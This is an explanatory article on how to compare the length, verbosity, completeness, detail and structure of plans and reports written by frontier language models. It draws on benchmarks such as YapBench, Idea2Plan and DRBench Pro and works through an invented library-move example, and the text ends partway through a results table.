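# Comparing the length, detail and structure of plans and reports written by frontier language models

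## What is compared: length, detail, completeness and structure

Frontier language models, the most capable systems that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer at a given time, can now write long documents such as project plans, research proposals, briefings and market reports. Given the same request, different models produce documents that vary in length, in how much of the subject they cover, in how much detail they give and in how they are organised. In *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025) put the same 100 questions to four commercial research systems, which search the web and then write a report with citations. Perplexity's reports averaged about 1,200 tokens (a token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one), while those from Google's Gemini averaged about 9,200. Reports that differ this much in length will usually differ in other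 ways too, and a fair comparison has to assess each difference separately.

### One request, two plans

Suppose a town is moving its public library, with 80,000 books, into a new building over one summer. (The example and its figures are invented.) The library's director gives two models the same request to write a plan for the move. Plan A is 1,000 words long and Plan B is 2,500. A fact-checker picks out every checkable claim in both plans, such as the number of books that fit on a metre of shelf. The director also marks each plan against a rubric, which lists 20 things that a good plan for this move should contain.

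| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Checkable claims | 40 | 100 |
| Correct claims | 36 | 80 |
| Share of claims that are correct | 90% | 80% |
| Rubric criteria met | 12 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Share of criteria met | 60% | 80% |

Plan B contains more of what the director wanted than Plan A, and more than twice as many true statements. It also contains 20 false statements, compared with 4 in Plan A, and takes two and a half times as long to read.

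### Length and verbosity

Length is the amount of text in the final document, measured in words, characters or tokens. Token counts are hard to compare across models because each model family splits text into tokens differently, so the same paragraph can have different counts.

Many models also produce reasoning tokens, text in which the model works out its answer before or between the parts that the user sees. According to *Reasoning models*, a page of OpenAI's developer documentation, API customers do not see these tokens but still pay for them. The tokens are not part of the document, and there can be so many that a length count including them would mostly measure reasoning. In *Spicing up Genetic Netlist Generation with LLMs* (2026), one version of the model Qwen3.5 averaged about 21,800 characters of thinking for 1,300 characters of final output.

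Verbosity is length beyond what the content needs. For very simple requests, *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the number of characters beyond the shortest answer that is still correct, clear and sufficient. If someone asks for a capital city, one word is enough, so nearly all of a 300-character reply is excess. The idea also applies to a plan for moving a library, although nobody can identify the shortest sufficient plan with the same confidence. If Plan B ended every section by repeating it, and the repeats came to 500 words, the director could cut them and lose nothing. If Plan B's additional words are needed to explain four more criteria, the plan is longer but not more verbose.

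*AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026) compared letters that three models wrote to ask health insurers to approve a treatment, 45 from each model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 610 words and GPT-4o 372. The longer letters more often cited clinical trials and set out follow-up plans. GPT-4o's letters were clinically adequate but tended to omit both. Word counts alone don't show whether the extra 240 words are verbosity, because that depends on whether the insurer's reviewer wants the added evidence.

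### Completeness and detail

Completeness, which many papers call coverage, is the share of the expected content that a document contains. To calculate it, evaluators first divide the expected content into content units, which are pieces that can be checked separately, such as a fact, a step or a requirement. In the library example, the 20 criteria are the content units, so Plan A is 60% complete and Plan B is 80% complete.

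Detail is how specific and developed the content is on the points a text covers. One plan might include the line "hire a removal firm", while another might include "by 1 March, hire a firm that has moved a library before, with two crews of six and separate insurance for the local-history collection". Both lines meet a criterion that asks for a removal firm, so the plans are equally complete on that point, but only the longer line gives the director a deadline and requirements for choosing the firm.

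*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between breadth and depth when scoring research reports. It arranges the expected content of each report as a tree with ten main branches. Breadth measures how well a report covers the branches, and depth measures how far it follows chains of related facts along them. Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research scored lower than the Chinese model GLM 5.2 on breadth (40% against 45%) but higher on depth (54% against 47%), which shows how a single coverage figure can hide a real difference between two reports. The two systems searched with different tools, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the models themselves. Depth is also not quite the same as detail, since a report can follow a long chain of facts without giving a single date or quantity.

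### Structure

Structure is how a document divides, orders and connects its content. Headings, bullet points and tables only display it. If Plan A's steps were shuffled, so that the movers arrive in week two and somebody measures the new shelves in week five, it would be a bad plan to follow. It would still have 1,000 words and 36 correct claims, and it would still meet 12 criteria unless one of them covers order. With neat headings and numbered steps, it would also look well organised.

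Graders often put all this under one label. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), for instance, scores research reports on comprehensiveness, factuality and presentation, and presentation covers organisation, format and professional language. In *DEER*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2025) scored structural coherence separately from format and style, on a scale from 1 to 10, and all 16 systems they tested did better on format. Harsher criteria for structure may explain some of that gap, but they would not easily explain why it ranged from 0.8 points for some systems to 1.9 for a research system built on Qwen3, which scored 7.1 for format and 5.1 for coherence. Every system scored even lower on fulfilling the request than on coherence.

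### Accuracy

The kind of accuracy that matters most here is factual precision, the share of a document's checkable claims that are correct. It is 90% for Plan A and 80% for Plan B. Huang, Yan and colleagues point out that checks of factuality cannot penalise omissions. For example, a plan consisting of one true sentence would score 100% even though it would be useless.

In some kinds of document, most failures are omissions. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested models on writing briefs for military planners, in which the writer must state the problem before anyone proposes a solution. The researchers sorted some 32,000 failures to meet a requirement by searching the grader's explanations for keywords. About 60% were outright omissions and under 2% were incorrect or unsupported content, although the method left 28% unsorted. The researchers also counted specific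 mistakes, such as treating an uncertain attribution as confirmed. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest of these but ranked fifth on coverage.

Fan and colleagues compared four research systems and also found that the longest reports, Gemini's, were not the most comprehensive. Qwen's reports, at about 5,500 tokens, scored highest on comprehensiveness. Perplexity's were the shortest and scored lowest on comprehensiveness but highest on coherence. A language model gave these scores on a scale from 0 to 4, and its quality scores for individual reports differed from human experts' scores by 0.72 on average. Differences of 0.1 or 0.2 therefore mean little, but the gap in comprehensiveness between Qwen (3.80) and Perplexity (3.16) is harder to dismiss.

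### Plans, reports and the missing answer key

A plan is a proposal for action, and a report is an account of facts. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the difference in *Intention* (1957) with two lists, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) recounts. A shopper carries a shopping list, and a detective follows and writes down what goes into the basket. If either list doesn't match the basket, the detective corrects the list he has written, while the shopper corrects what is in the basket.

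"Move the children's section first" is an instruction, like an item on a shopping list. It may be poor advice, but it isn't false. The plan also relies on facts about shelves, floors and contracts, and the fact-checker counted those. The 90% and 80% therefore apply to the facts behind each plan and don't measure whether its advice is good.

It is much harder to settle whether a plan is good. Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, argued that policies for social problems cannot be correct or false in any meaningful sense. Moving a library is an easier problem than the ones they had in mind, but its director could close for six weeks or stay open and move one floor at a time, and both plans could be sound. Huang, Cucerzan and colleagues (2025), in *Idea2Plan*, met the same difficulty with research plans, where two equally good plans for one idea may use different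 datasets. The obvious test is to carry the plans out, but this is slow and expensive, as Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) note in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, and in medicine trying out a flawed plan also raises ethical problems. The library will move only once, so the director cannot try both plans.

Reports are harder to compare than they look, because each claim in them is true or false but the choice of claims is not. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *ResearchRubrics* that research requests often have no single correct answer, and two reports on the same question can select different facts and still serve the reader well. Even a statement that is faithful to its source and well cited can be wrong for the person asking. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a model of that name, gives the example of a medical guideline that newer evidence has superseded.

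A grader cannot mark a plan or a report by its similarity to one reference text. The grading guidelines in *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) also set different priorities for different requests, putting actionable steps and creativity first for planning, completeness first for research questions, and depth first for analysis.

### Rubrics, model judges and win rates

A rubric replaces the missing answer key with a list of criteria for one task. A criterion for the library might be "Does the plan say where the books go if the new building is not ready?" A plan that closes the library and a plan that keeps it open can both earn full marks, which would be impossible if they were graded against a reference text. Rubrics vary a lot in size. Goel and colleagues used ten must-have features for each research goal, Sharma and colleagues between 20 and 43 criteria for each request, and Lafuente-Mercado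 and colleagues between 74 and 170 for each scenario. Some rubrics also subtract points for particular mistakes. No rubric gives credit for a good idea that its author did not foresee, which is a weakness of the method.

Marking hundreds of long documents by hand costs too much, so researchers usually use a model judge, a language model that grades or compares the output of other models. In *Idea2Plan*, Huang, Cucerzan and colleagues tested five judges on 30 plans that people had already graded. The best judge, GPT-5, reached an F1 score of 0.94, where 1 means full agreement with the human verdicts. All five judges wrongly passed more criteria than they wrongly failed. Judges can also have a length bias, a tendency to favour longer text when the quality is the same.

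A person or a model can judge two documents side by side and pick the better one, instead of marking each against a list. A model's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins. Goel and colleagues showed machine-learning experts research plans from the same model before and after additional training, and the experts preferred the trained model's plan for 70% of the research goals. This win rate alone doesn't show whether they chose those plans for their coverage, soundness or length.

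### Is Plan B better?

The table does not show which plan is better. Plan B is ahead by 20 percentage points on completeness, while Plan A is ahead by 10 on factual precision and is much shorter. The answer also depends on which criteria each plan meets. Plan B misses four, and Plan A could meet all four of them. In that case, eight criteria are met by both plans, four only by Plan A and eight only by Plan B. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues give 9 points to a requirement whose absence breaks the analysis and 2 to a useful nuance. If Plan A's four are all 9-point requirements and Plan B's eight are all nuances, Plan A gains 36 points from them and Plan B gains 16, so Plan A scores higher despite meeting fewer criteria.

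The errors need the same scrutiny, because one wrong figure for the weight the new floors can bear might do more harm than twenty wrong dates in a paragraph on the library's history. The director would also want to know how much of the additional 1,500 words is repetition, and whether the staff who have to follow the plan will read 2,500 words.

The director also needs to know whether both models got the same instructions about length, and whether either would produce a similar plan if asked again. If a judge preferred Plan B, another question is whether that preference would remain under length control, meaning any method that removes or limits the effect of length on a comparison. One pair of documents is far too few to determine which model to use for the next plan.

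## Measuring length and verbosity

Plan A has 1,000 words and Plan B has 2,500, which anyone can check with a word processor. Both figures depend on what the director counts as part of the plan and on the unit of measurement. A single plan may also be much longer or shorter than its model usually writes.

### Deciding what belongs to the document

The first step is to exclude reasoning tokens, which some published length figures include. For example, an OpenAI chart for its open models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b plots accuracy on maths and science questions against "COT + Answer length", where COT (chain of thought) means the model's reasoning. The chart helps show how much accuracy improves when a model reasons for longer, but it doesn't show how long the answers alone are.

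Removing the reasoning is easy when a system returns it separately. In *Ministral 3*, a report on a family of small models from the company Mistral, Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) describe removing the thinking from each response before a model scored it. Removing it is harder when it appears in the answer itself. This happened when they added more examples of long reasoning to the training data of their ordinary chat models, which began to write lines such as "Wait, but let's check another way" in their answers. If a plan contains such passages, the director should include them in its length, because the staff would have to read them.

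Models tend to add conversational text before or after a document, such as a sentence introducing the plan or an offer to turn it into a spreadsheet. Some save the plan as a file and summarise it in the chat. A sensible rule is to count only the text that would go to the people who will use the plan.

A length measure also needs a rule for whether to count formatting symbols. Most chat models write in Markdown, which uses plain symbols to mark headings, bold text and tables. Readers usually see only the formatted result, and Borisov and colleagues leave Markdown characters out of their counts. The symbols hardly change the word count of a long plan, but they can add many characters and tokens to a document full of tables.

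Readers see tables, code and reference lists, and how to count them depends on the document. A table of shelf measurements is part of the content of a library plan. Leaving it out would make a model that uses tables look more concise than one that puts the same measurements into sentences. Code is better counted separately, in lines, because people don't read it at the speed of prose. Reference lists can change a comparison substantially. If 400 of Plan B's 2,500 words were references, its main text would be 2.1 times as long as Plan A, not 2.5 times. It is safest to give both figures and apply the same rule to every model.

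### Words, characters and tokens

Developers see token counts more often than any other measure of length, because companies charge by the token. The same text can have different token counts even within one model family, because companies sometimes change the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026, it warned that the new tokenizer could produce 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before from the same input, depending on the type of content. Anthropic put the increase at roughly 30% over models older than Opus 4.7 in its documentation for a later model, Claude Fable 5.1.

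Anyone can check figures like these with the tool described in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons* (Willison, 2026), which counts the tokens in the same text under several Claude models. Willison later noted that the same text also produces about 30% more tokens in Claude Sonnet 5 than in Sonnet 4.6.

A 30% difference between tokenizers is enough to reverse a comparison of length. Suppose one model writes a plan of 1,000 words and another writes one of 1,200. An older tokenizer might split these into 1,300 and 1,560 tokens. If the first model uses a newer tokenizer that produces 30% more tokens, its plan comes to 1,690, so the plan that is shorter in words has the higher token count.

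A rise in cost also doesn't show that answers got longer. In *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, Summerville looked at usage that moved from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 on OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models. Costs rose by 12–27%, except on short prompts, though the price per token was unchanged. Anthropic had also said that Opus 4.7 thinks more at higher effort levels, so the increase could come from the tokenizer, more reasoning or longer answers.

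Running every document through the same tokenizer makes token counts comparable, but few readers have a sense of how long 1,690 tokens is. Word and character counts are safer because they don't depend on any company's tokenizer and readers already understand them.

Word counts suit English prose but are a poor measure of some other text. A web address counts as one word however long it is, a line of code may have hardly any spaces, and Chinese is normally written without spaces between words. Character counts avoid these problems, and Borisov and colleagues use them to compare models without relying on any one tokenizer. However, one Chinese character can carry as much meaning as a whole English word, so length comparisons work best within one language.

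Tokens are still the right unit for measuring cost. Borisov and colleagues also calculate what each model's excess text costs per 1,000 prompts. They count tokens with the model's own tokenizer because the bill depends on that count.

### Variation between runs

Suppose the director sends the same request to each model five times and gets plans of these lengths. (The figures are invented, like the rest of the example.)

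| | Model that wrote Plan A | Model that wrote Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Words in each run | 900; 950; 1,000; 1,050; 1,100 | 700; 2,300; 2,500; 2,600; 2,900 |
| Median | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Mean | 1,000 | 2,200 |
| Standard deviation | 71 | 775 |
| Standard deviation ÷ mean | 7% | 35% |

Plan B's model stopped early in one run, which lowered its mean length from 2,575 words to 2,200. The median fell only from 2,550 to 2,500, so it is a better guide to the length the director should expect from one request. Because the median barely reflects the failure, it should be reported with a measure of spread. The standard deviation measures how far the runs typically lie from the mean, and dividing it by the mean lets readers compare the spread of short and long documents.

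If the director also asked both models for a one-page notice to staff, pooling the lengths of the notices and plans would obscure any difference between the models, because notices are much shorter than plans. It is better to calculate each model's median length for each request and compare the models on one request at a time.

*On Stable Long-Form Generation* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces VOLTBench, a benchmark for measuring this kind of variation. Each task requires a document with a set number of sections, from 5 to 500, and a minimum length for each section. Some of the documents are free prose, such as stories and diaries, and others have a strict form, such as company profiles or libraries of Python functions. Each task comes in English and Chinese, with instructions that range from simple to highly specific. The researchers ran each task five times and calculated the same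 two measures of spread as in the table above.

When asked for 100 sections in English, GPT-4o mini averaged 959 words, under 5% of the requested length, with a standard deviation of 34% of the mean. LongWriter-8B, a model trained specifically to write long texts, averaged 6,320 words, or 32% of the target, with a standard deviation of 45% of the mean. The models failed about half the time on requests for up to 50 sections, and none completed the task as instructed above 50. Some stopped early, for example after 10 of 40 sections, and others wrote the first few sections and then skipped to the last one.

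A small spread can mean that a model consistently falls short. Claude 3.5 Sonnet varied by only 1.9%, the least of any model, but it averaged 176 words and wrote only two of 100 sections every time. He et al. read the most variable outputs and found mainly early stops and repetitive loops, rather than different stories on each run.

The way a program picks each token from the model's predictions also affects length. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, averaged 445 words on the 100-section task. He and colleagues raised that average to 15,651 words without retraining the model. They changed the selection step to prevent the model from ending the document before the last section and to push it towards the next section's title once a section was long enough.

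These failure rates come from 2024 and 2025 models, several of them small, so they are weak evidence of how often a current frontier model would stop early. Five runs also give only a rough estimate of spread. If lengths follow a bell curve, a standard deviation calculated from five runs is typically off by about a third. That is precise enough to distinguish 7% from 35%, but not 30% from 35%.

### Changes in output length over time

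Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, reported in 2025 that models' responses to benchmark questions were getting longer. Its data give the average number of output tokens on one science test and two mathematics tests for models released from June 2023 to April 2025. On the science test, GPQA Diamond, the average rose from 216 tokens for the June 2023 version of GPT-4 to 797 for GPT-4.1, released in April 2025. Among OpenAI's reasoning models, it rose from 2,990 for o1-preview in September 2024 to 7,607 for o3 in April 2025. According to DatologyAI's *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), Epoch AI found that average output grew by a factor of about 2.2 a year for models without separate reasoning and about 5 a year for reasoning models.

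The token counts for reasoning models almost certainly include the reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's count on GPQA Diamond is 591 without extended reasoning and 13,013 with it. The questions are multiple choice, so the final answers alone are unlikely to have become 22 times as long.

Most of the text from the other models is probably reasoning too, because the answer to a multiple-choice question is one letter. The trend therefore shows that models write out more of their reasoning than they used to, not that their plans and reports have become longer. Differences between tokenizers also affect the figures, but a 30% difference cannot explain fivefold growth in a year.

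A current model's maximum output length is not its typical output length. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a documentation page that also covers newer models, lists a maximum output of 128,000 tokens for Claude Fable 5.2. Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 have the same maximum, so it can't be used to tell which of these models writes the longest plans.

Total token use would also be a poor guide. Fable 5.2 always has thinking on and defaults to high effort, while Opus 5.5 defaults to medium, so the two could write plans of equal length but use very different numbers of tokens. To compare Fable 5.2 with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra or Google's Gemini 4, the director would need several finished plans from each model, with the reasoning removed and any effort or verbosity settings noted.

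### Measuring verbosity with YapBench

None of these counts measures whether the text was necessary. Some researchers still use "verbosity" to mean raw length. Liu and colleagues, for instance, plot verbosity against accuracy, with verbosity measured as the number of output tokens. By that definition, Plan B is more verbose than Plan A because it has more tokens, even if all of its text is necessary.

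In January 2026 Borisov and colleagues published YapBench, which applies their definition of verbosity, text beyond the shortest sufficient answer, to 304 prompts in English. Of these, 60 are empty or unclear messages, such as "help", to which the best reply is a brief acknowledgement or a request for clarification. Another 126 ask for a single fact, and 118 ask for one line of code. For each prompt the researchers wrote the shortest sufficient answer themselves and used it as the baseline. The baseline for "Who wrote 1984?" is "George Orwell", which has 13 characters. The score for one answer is

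YapScore = max(0, L − B)

where L is the number of characters in the answer that the user sees and B is the number in the baseline. A 100-character answer to the question about *1984* scores 87.

A model's YapIndex is the average of its median YapScores in the three categories, and a lower figure means less excess text. Using medians keeps a few very long answers from dominating, and weighting the categories equally stops the larger ones from counting for more. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the lowest YapIndex of the 76 models the researchers tested. Its medians were 18, 36 and 14, which average 22.7. The table compares it with four others from the ten lowest scorers.

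| Model | Unclear messages | Single facts | One line of code | YapIndex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 22.7 |
| Kimi K2-0905 | 81 | 38.5 | 14.5 | 44.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 138.5 | 58.5 | 2 | 66.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 30 | 42 | 155 | 75.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 | 86.8 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo's lead is larger than the uncertainty in the scores, which the researchers estimated by recalculating each index on random resamples of the prompts. The order of the models below it is much less certain. GLM-4.7's index of 66.3 has a margin of about 41 either way, a range that includes the scores of every other model in the table except GPT-3.5 Turbo.

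The categories are also more informative for the director than the index. When users asked for a line of code, GLM-4.7 wrote almost nothing else, but its typical reply to an unclear message was 138.5 characters longer than the baseline. GPT-4.1 mini showed the opposite pattern, adding more text than GLM-4.7 to the line of code and less in reply to unclear messages.

There is only weak evidence that models have become steadily more long-winded since GPT-3.5 Turbo, which dates from the early days of ChatGPT. Across 57 models with known release dates, the correlation between date and YapIndex was 0.21, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The newer GPT-5 gave the shortest answers to questions about single facts, with a median excess of 8.5 characters.

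A low YapIndex doesn't mean that a model's answers are correct. Borisov and colleagues did not check correctness, because they considered the factual and coding prompts too easy for nearly any model to get wrong. On harder questions, a model can give short answers that are mostly wrong. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged about 100 tokens on GPQA Diamond and got 27% or 28% of the questions right, depending on the version. Guessing among the four options would get 25%.

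### Why long plans have no obvious baseline

The YapBench method needs prompts with one task and one correct answer. The baseline is the shortest sufficient answer, so removing anything from it should make it wrong or unclear. Where reviewers kept disagreeing about the baseline, Borisov and colleagues rewrote the prompt or dropped it. A request for a plan to move a library would probably be rewritten or dropped, because one reviewer might want a full fallback plan in case the new building is late, while another might accept a sentence.

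Suppose one reviewer sets the baseline at 800 words and the other at 2,000. Plan B then has an excess of 1,700 words by the first baseline and 500 by the second, while Plan A has an excess of 200 by the first and 0 by the second. The 0 is misleading because the formula has no penalty for falling below the baseline. Plan A is 1,000 words short of the second baseline but gets the same result as a plan that is exactly long enough. This hardly matters for a question such as "Who wrote 1984?", since an answer much shorter than "George Orwell" is unlikely to be sufficient, but a plan can easily leave out half of what the director needs.

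A more practical method is to start from the finished plan and see how much an editor can cut without losing content. If 500 of Plan B's words only repeat earlier sections, a fifth of the plan is removable. Borisov and colleagues automate this with a metric called ConCISE, in which one model writes shortened versions of an answer and another checks that they keep its meaning. ConCISE needs no baseline, but the results depend on which models do the shortening and checking and on how they are prompted. It also measures only repetition and loose wording. A long digression on the library's history might be impossible to shorten without losing facts, even if the plan doesn't need any of them.

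### Content density

A simple way to relate length to content is to divide the number of content units by the number of words:

density = content units ÷ words × 1,000

Density here is the number of rubric criteria a plan meets per 1,000 words. Plan A meets 12 criteria in 1,000 words, so its density is 12. Plan B meets 16 in 2,500 words, so its density is 6.4. If the director cut 500 words of repetition from Plan B, its density would rise to 8.

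Whether Plan B looks padded, as it does in these figures, depends on the unit chosen. Plan A has 40 checkable claims and Plan B has 100, so both make 40 claims per 1,000 words. If only correct claims count, Plan A has 36 per 1,000 words and Plan B has 32. The plans are therefore about equally dense in facts, and the director would have to read Plan B to find out whether its additional facts are useful detail or a digression.

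The rubric also limits the density a long plan can reach. It has 20 criteria, so a 2,500-word plan that met all of them would have a density of 8 and rank below Plan A, which misses eight criteria. A 100-word list that met five criteria would have a density of 50 but be only 25% complete. Density is most useful for comparing documents of similar length or completeness.

Density also doesn't account for errors, and it gives a trivial criterion the same weight as a vital one. It gives no credit for detail either. "Hire a removal firm" meets its criterion in four words. A version that adds a deadline, two crews and separate insurance meets the same criterion in 24 words, so it has a sixth of the density, even though only this version specifies what the director should ask for.

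## Measuring completeness and detail

Plan A meets 12 of the director's 20 criteria for a good plan for the move, and Plan B meets 16. These scores depend on which criteria the director chose, and a different list could have put Plan A ahead.

### From expected content to a score

To measure completeness, evaluators usually decide what a good document should contain, divide that content into units, check the document for each unit and combine the results into a score. Methods differ mainly in where the expected content comes from and how much each unit counts.

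Researchers used this procedure long before today's language models, because they needed to compare summaries that had picked different facts from the same articles. In *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* (2004), Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau proposed the pyramid method, in which several people first summarise the same source. Annotators then identify the content units in these summaries and weight each unit by the number of summaries that contain it. The weights form a pyramid because few units appear in every summary and many appear in only one. A new summary's score is the total weight of its units divided by the highest total possible for the same number of units.

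Suppose four librarians each wrote a plan for the move. If all four plans included measuring the new shelves, that unit would have a weight of 4, while a farewell party that appeared in only one plan would have a weight of 1. A model's plan with only these two units would total 5. If at least one other unit also had a weight of 4, the best possible total for two units would be 8, so the plan would score 5 out of 8, or 63%.

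Recent benchmarks usually take the expected content from a single reference document or source, which is far cheaper than collecting four expert plans for every request.

### Idea2Plan: yes/no questions for plans

The rubrics in *Idea2Plan* come from published research papers. Huang, Cucerzan and colleagues chose 200 papers from ICML 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and excluded any that had been online before October 2024, when the training data of the newest model they tested ended. This made it unlikely that a model had memorised the papers. For each paper, OpenAI's o4-mini turned the abstract into a short research idea, which was all the tested models saw. It also extracted a reference plan from the full text and wrote a rubric from that plan.

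Each rubric consists of yes/no questions in five sections: introduction, key literature, methods, first experiments, and resources and ethics. One of the papers studies jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. It measures how much a jailbreak worsens the model's answers, which it calls the jailbreak tax. One question in its rubric is "Does the plan ask whether model size influences the severity of the jailbreak tax?"

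A section's score is the share of its questions that get a yes. The benchmark averages the five section scores to get each paper's score, then averages across papers. A question therefore counts for more in a section with fewer questions. The jailbreak rubric has 16 questions about the introduction and seven about the experiments, so each question about the experiments counts for more than twice as much as one about the introduction.

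The researchers left out timelines and logistics, which they thought a model could not easily determine. These make up most of a library move, so the director could use the method but not the five sections.

To check the grading, two people independently answered every question for 30 plans. They agreed on 88.4% of the answers, and a third person settled the rest. Two people who answered at random would also agree quite often, so the researchers calculated Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

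kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The result was 0.768, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 50% of the answers. The annotators' agreement was about three quarters of the way from chance to perfect.

Among the model judges, o4-mini agreed with the human graders on 89.6% of questions, GPT-5 mini on 83.3%, GPT-4.1 mini on 83.0% and GPT-4.1 on 82.2%. The researchers used o4-mini for their main evaluation. GPT-5 had a higher F1 score, but it cost 17 cents per plan, compared with 10 cents for o4-mini.

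Some of the judges were much more lenient than others. Human graders had also passed 74% of the criteria that GPT-5 mini passed, and 86% of those that o4-mini passed. Leniency raises every model's score and can change the ranking if some models write more passages that nearly meet a criterion.

GPT-5's plan for the jailbreak paper contains one of these near misses. One rubric item is whether the plan will analyse how the jailbreak tax varies with task difficulty. The plan included an optional check of whether jailbreaks do more damage to multi-step reasoning. The judge marked the item as not met because its instructions allow only explicit matches, not vague or implied ones. Another grader could reasonably have marked it as met.

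### DRBench Pro: a tree of expected content

*DRBench Pro*, which Huang, Yan and colleagues published in October 2026, takes the expected content of research reports from Wikipedia. The researchers picked 48 starting topics, two in each of 24 subject areas, including the Cunard shipping line and the Hugo Award. Claude Opus 4.8 selected 50 links from the article on each topic, then up to five links from each of those 50 pages, and then up to five from each page those links led to. The resulting 48 trees have an average of 1,529 links each.

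Each test case uses ten of a tree's 50 main branches, and each tree provides three cases, for a total of 144 cases. For every link in a case, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote one criterion about how the two linked pages are related. There are about 306 criteria per case and 44,102 in total. The same model wrote the research request for each case and was instructed not to name the linked pages in it. The system under test receives only the request.

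One tree starts from roguelikes, a genre of video game in which players explore randomly generated dungeons. A link leads to the 1980 game *Rogue*, with the criterion that the report must identify it as the genre's forerunner and namesake. The next link leads to permadeath, the rule that a dead character stays dead. From there, another leads to "save scumming", which means restoring a copy of a saved game to get round permadeath.

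About 80% of the criteria are three links away from the starting topic, so a simple count would mostly measure remote points. The benchmark therefore calculates scores from the ends of the tree towards its root. A model judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, first checks every criterion. If the report fully meets the criterion for the link that leads to page v, then x(v) is 1, and otherwise it is 0. For a page with nothing below it, breadth B(v) and depth D(v) both equal x(v). For any other page except the root, breadth is

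B(v) = βx(v) + (1 − β)m(v)

where m(v) is the average breadth of the pages directly below v, and β is 0.6. The report's breadth is the average of B(v) across the main branches, so every branch counts equally.

The formula for depth is

D(v) = αx(v) + (1 − α)d(v)[η + (1 − η)x(v)]

where α is 0.25 and η is 0.75. Here d(v) is a weighted average of the depth scores directly below v. The calculation sorts these scores from highest to lowest and gives each one half the weight of the one before:

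d = (y₁ + y₂/2 + y₃/4 + …) ÷ (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …)

The report's depth is the same weighted average across the main branches. A report can therefore earn a high depth score by following a few chains a long way. The term in square brackets is 1 if the report covers the link to v and 0.75 if it doesn't, so a gap in a chain removes a quarter of the credit for everything beyond it.

The overall score is the geometric mean of breadth and depth, √(breadth × depth), which penalises an imbalance between them. A report with 80% breadth and 20% depth would score 40%, while an ordinary average would give it 50%.

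### Two reports with equal coverage

Suppose the library's director also asks two models for a report on how other towns have moved their libraries. The tree for this example has two main branches, removal firms and mobile libraries, with two points under each.

| Criterion | Report C | Report D |
|---|---|---|
| **Removal firms:** towns hire specialist firms | Yes | Yes |
| The firms label crates by shelf | Yes | Yes |
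| The firms insure rare books separately | Yes | No |
| **Mobile libraries:** towns send them out during a move | No | Yes |
| They carry mostly children's books | No | No |
| They stop at schools | No | No |

Both reports meet three of the six criteria. Report C meets all the criteria for removal firms, so that branch has a breadth of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 = 1. It meets none for mobile libraries, so that branch has a breadth of 0 and the average is 50%. In Report D, the breadth is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 for removal firms and 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 for mobile libraries, so the average is 70%.

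For depth, Report C gets 0.25 + 0.75 × 1 = 1 for removal firms and 0 for mobile libraries. The higher score counts twice as much as the lower one, so the report's depth is (1 + 0/2) ÷ 1.5 = 67%. In Report D, the scores for the two further points about removal firms combine to (1 + 0/2) ÷ 1.5 = 0.667, which gives that branch 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.667 = 0.75. Mobile libraries get 0.25, so the report's depth is (0.75 + 0.25/2) ÷ 1.5 = 58%.

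| | Report C | Report D |
|---|---|---|
| Share of criteria met | 50% | 50% |
| Breadth | 50% | 70% |
| Depth | 67% | 58% |
| Overall | 58% | 64% |

A report that mentioned crate labels, insurance and stops at schools, but neither of the two general points, would also meet three criteria. Its breadth would be 30%, its depth 50% and its overall score only 39%, because it would leave out the general points that its details depend on.

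The formulas rank Report D higher because they give more points for some knowledge of both subjects than for full knowledge of one. A director who had already decided against mobile libraries would prefer Report C.

### Does the tree match expert judgement?

To check whether these weights are sensible, Huang, Yan and colleagues asked experts to rate 72 reports, six on each of 12 topics. Three experts scored each report for breadth, depth and overall quality without knowing which system had written it. The researchers then compared the experts' ranking with the benchmark's using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

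For overall quality, tau was 0.75 with the tree formulas and 0.51 with a simple count of criteria. Leaving ties aside, the formulas put about 88% of pairs of reports in the same order as the experts, and the count about 75%. Giving equal weight to each of the tree's three levels, which is much simpler, raised tau to 0.62. So a little under half of the improvement comes from keeping the most remote criteria from dominating. The gain is large, although the sample is small (twelve topics and six systems).

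The judge's individual verdicts were also close to human ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an average F1 score of 0.89 on 3,695 verdicts from 12 reports.

### Which systems covered the most?

The researchers tested 16 systems in July and August 2026, before the release of Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The table shows nine of the 16, including the highest and lowest scorers.

| System | Overall | Breadth | Depth | Average words |
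|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.0% | 53.1% | 61.9% | 5,273 |
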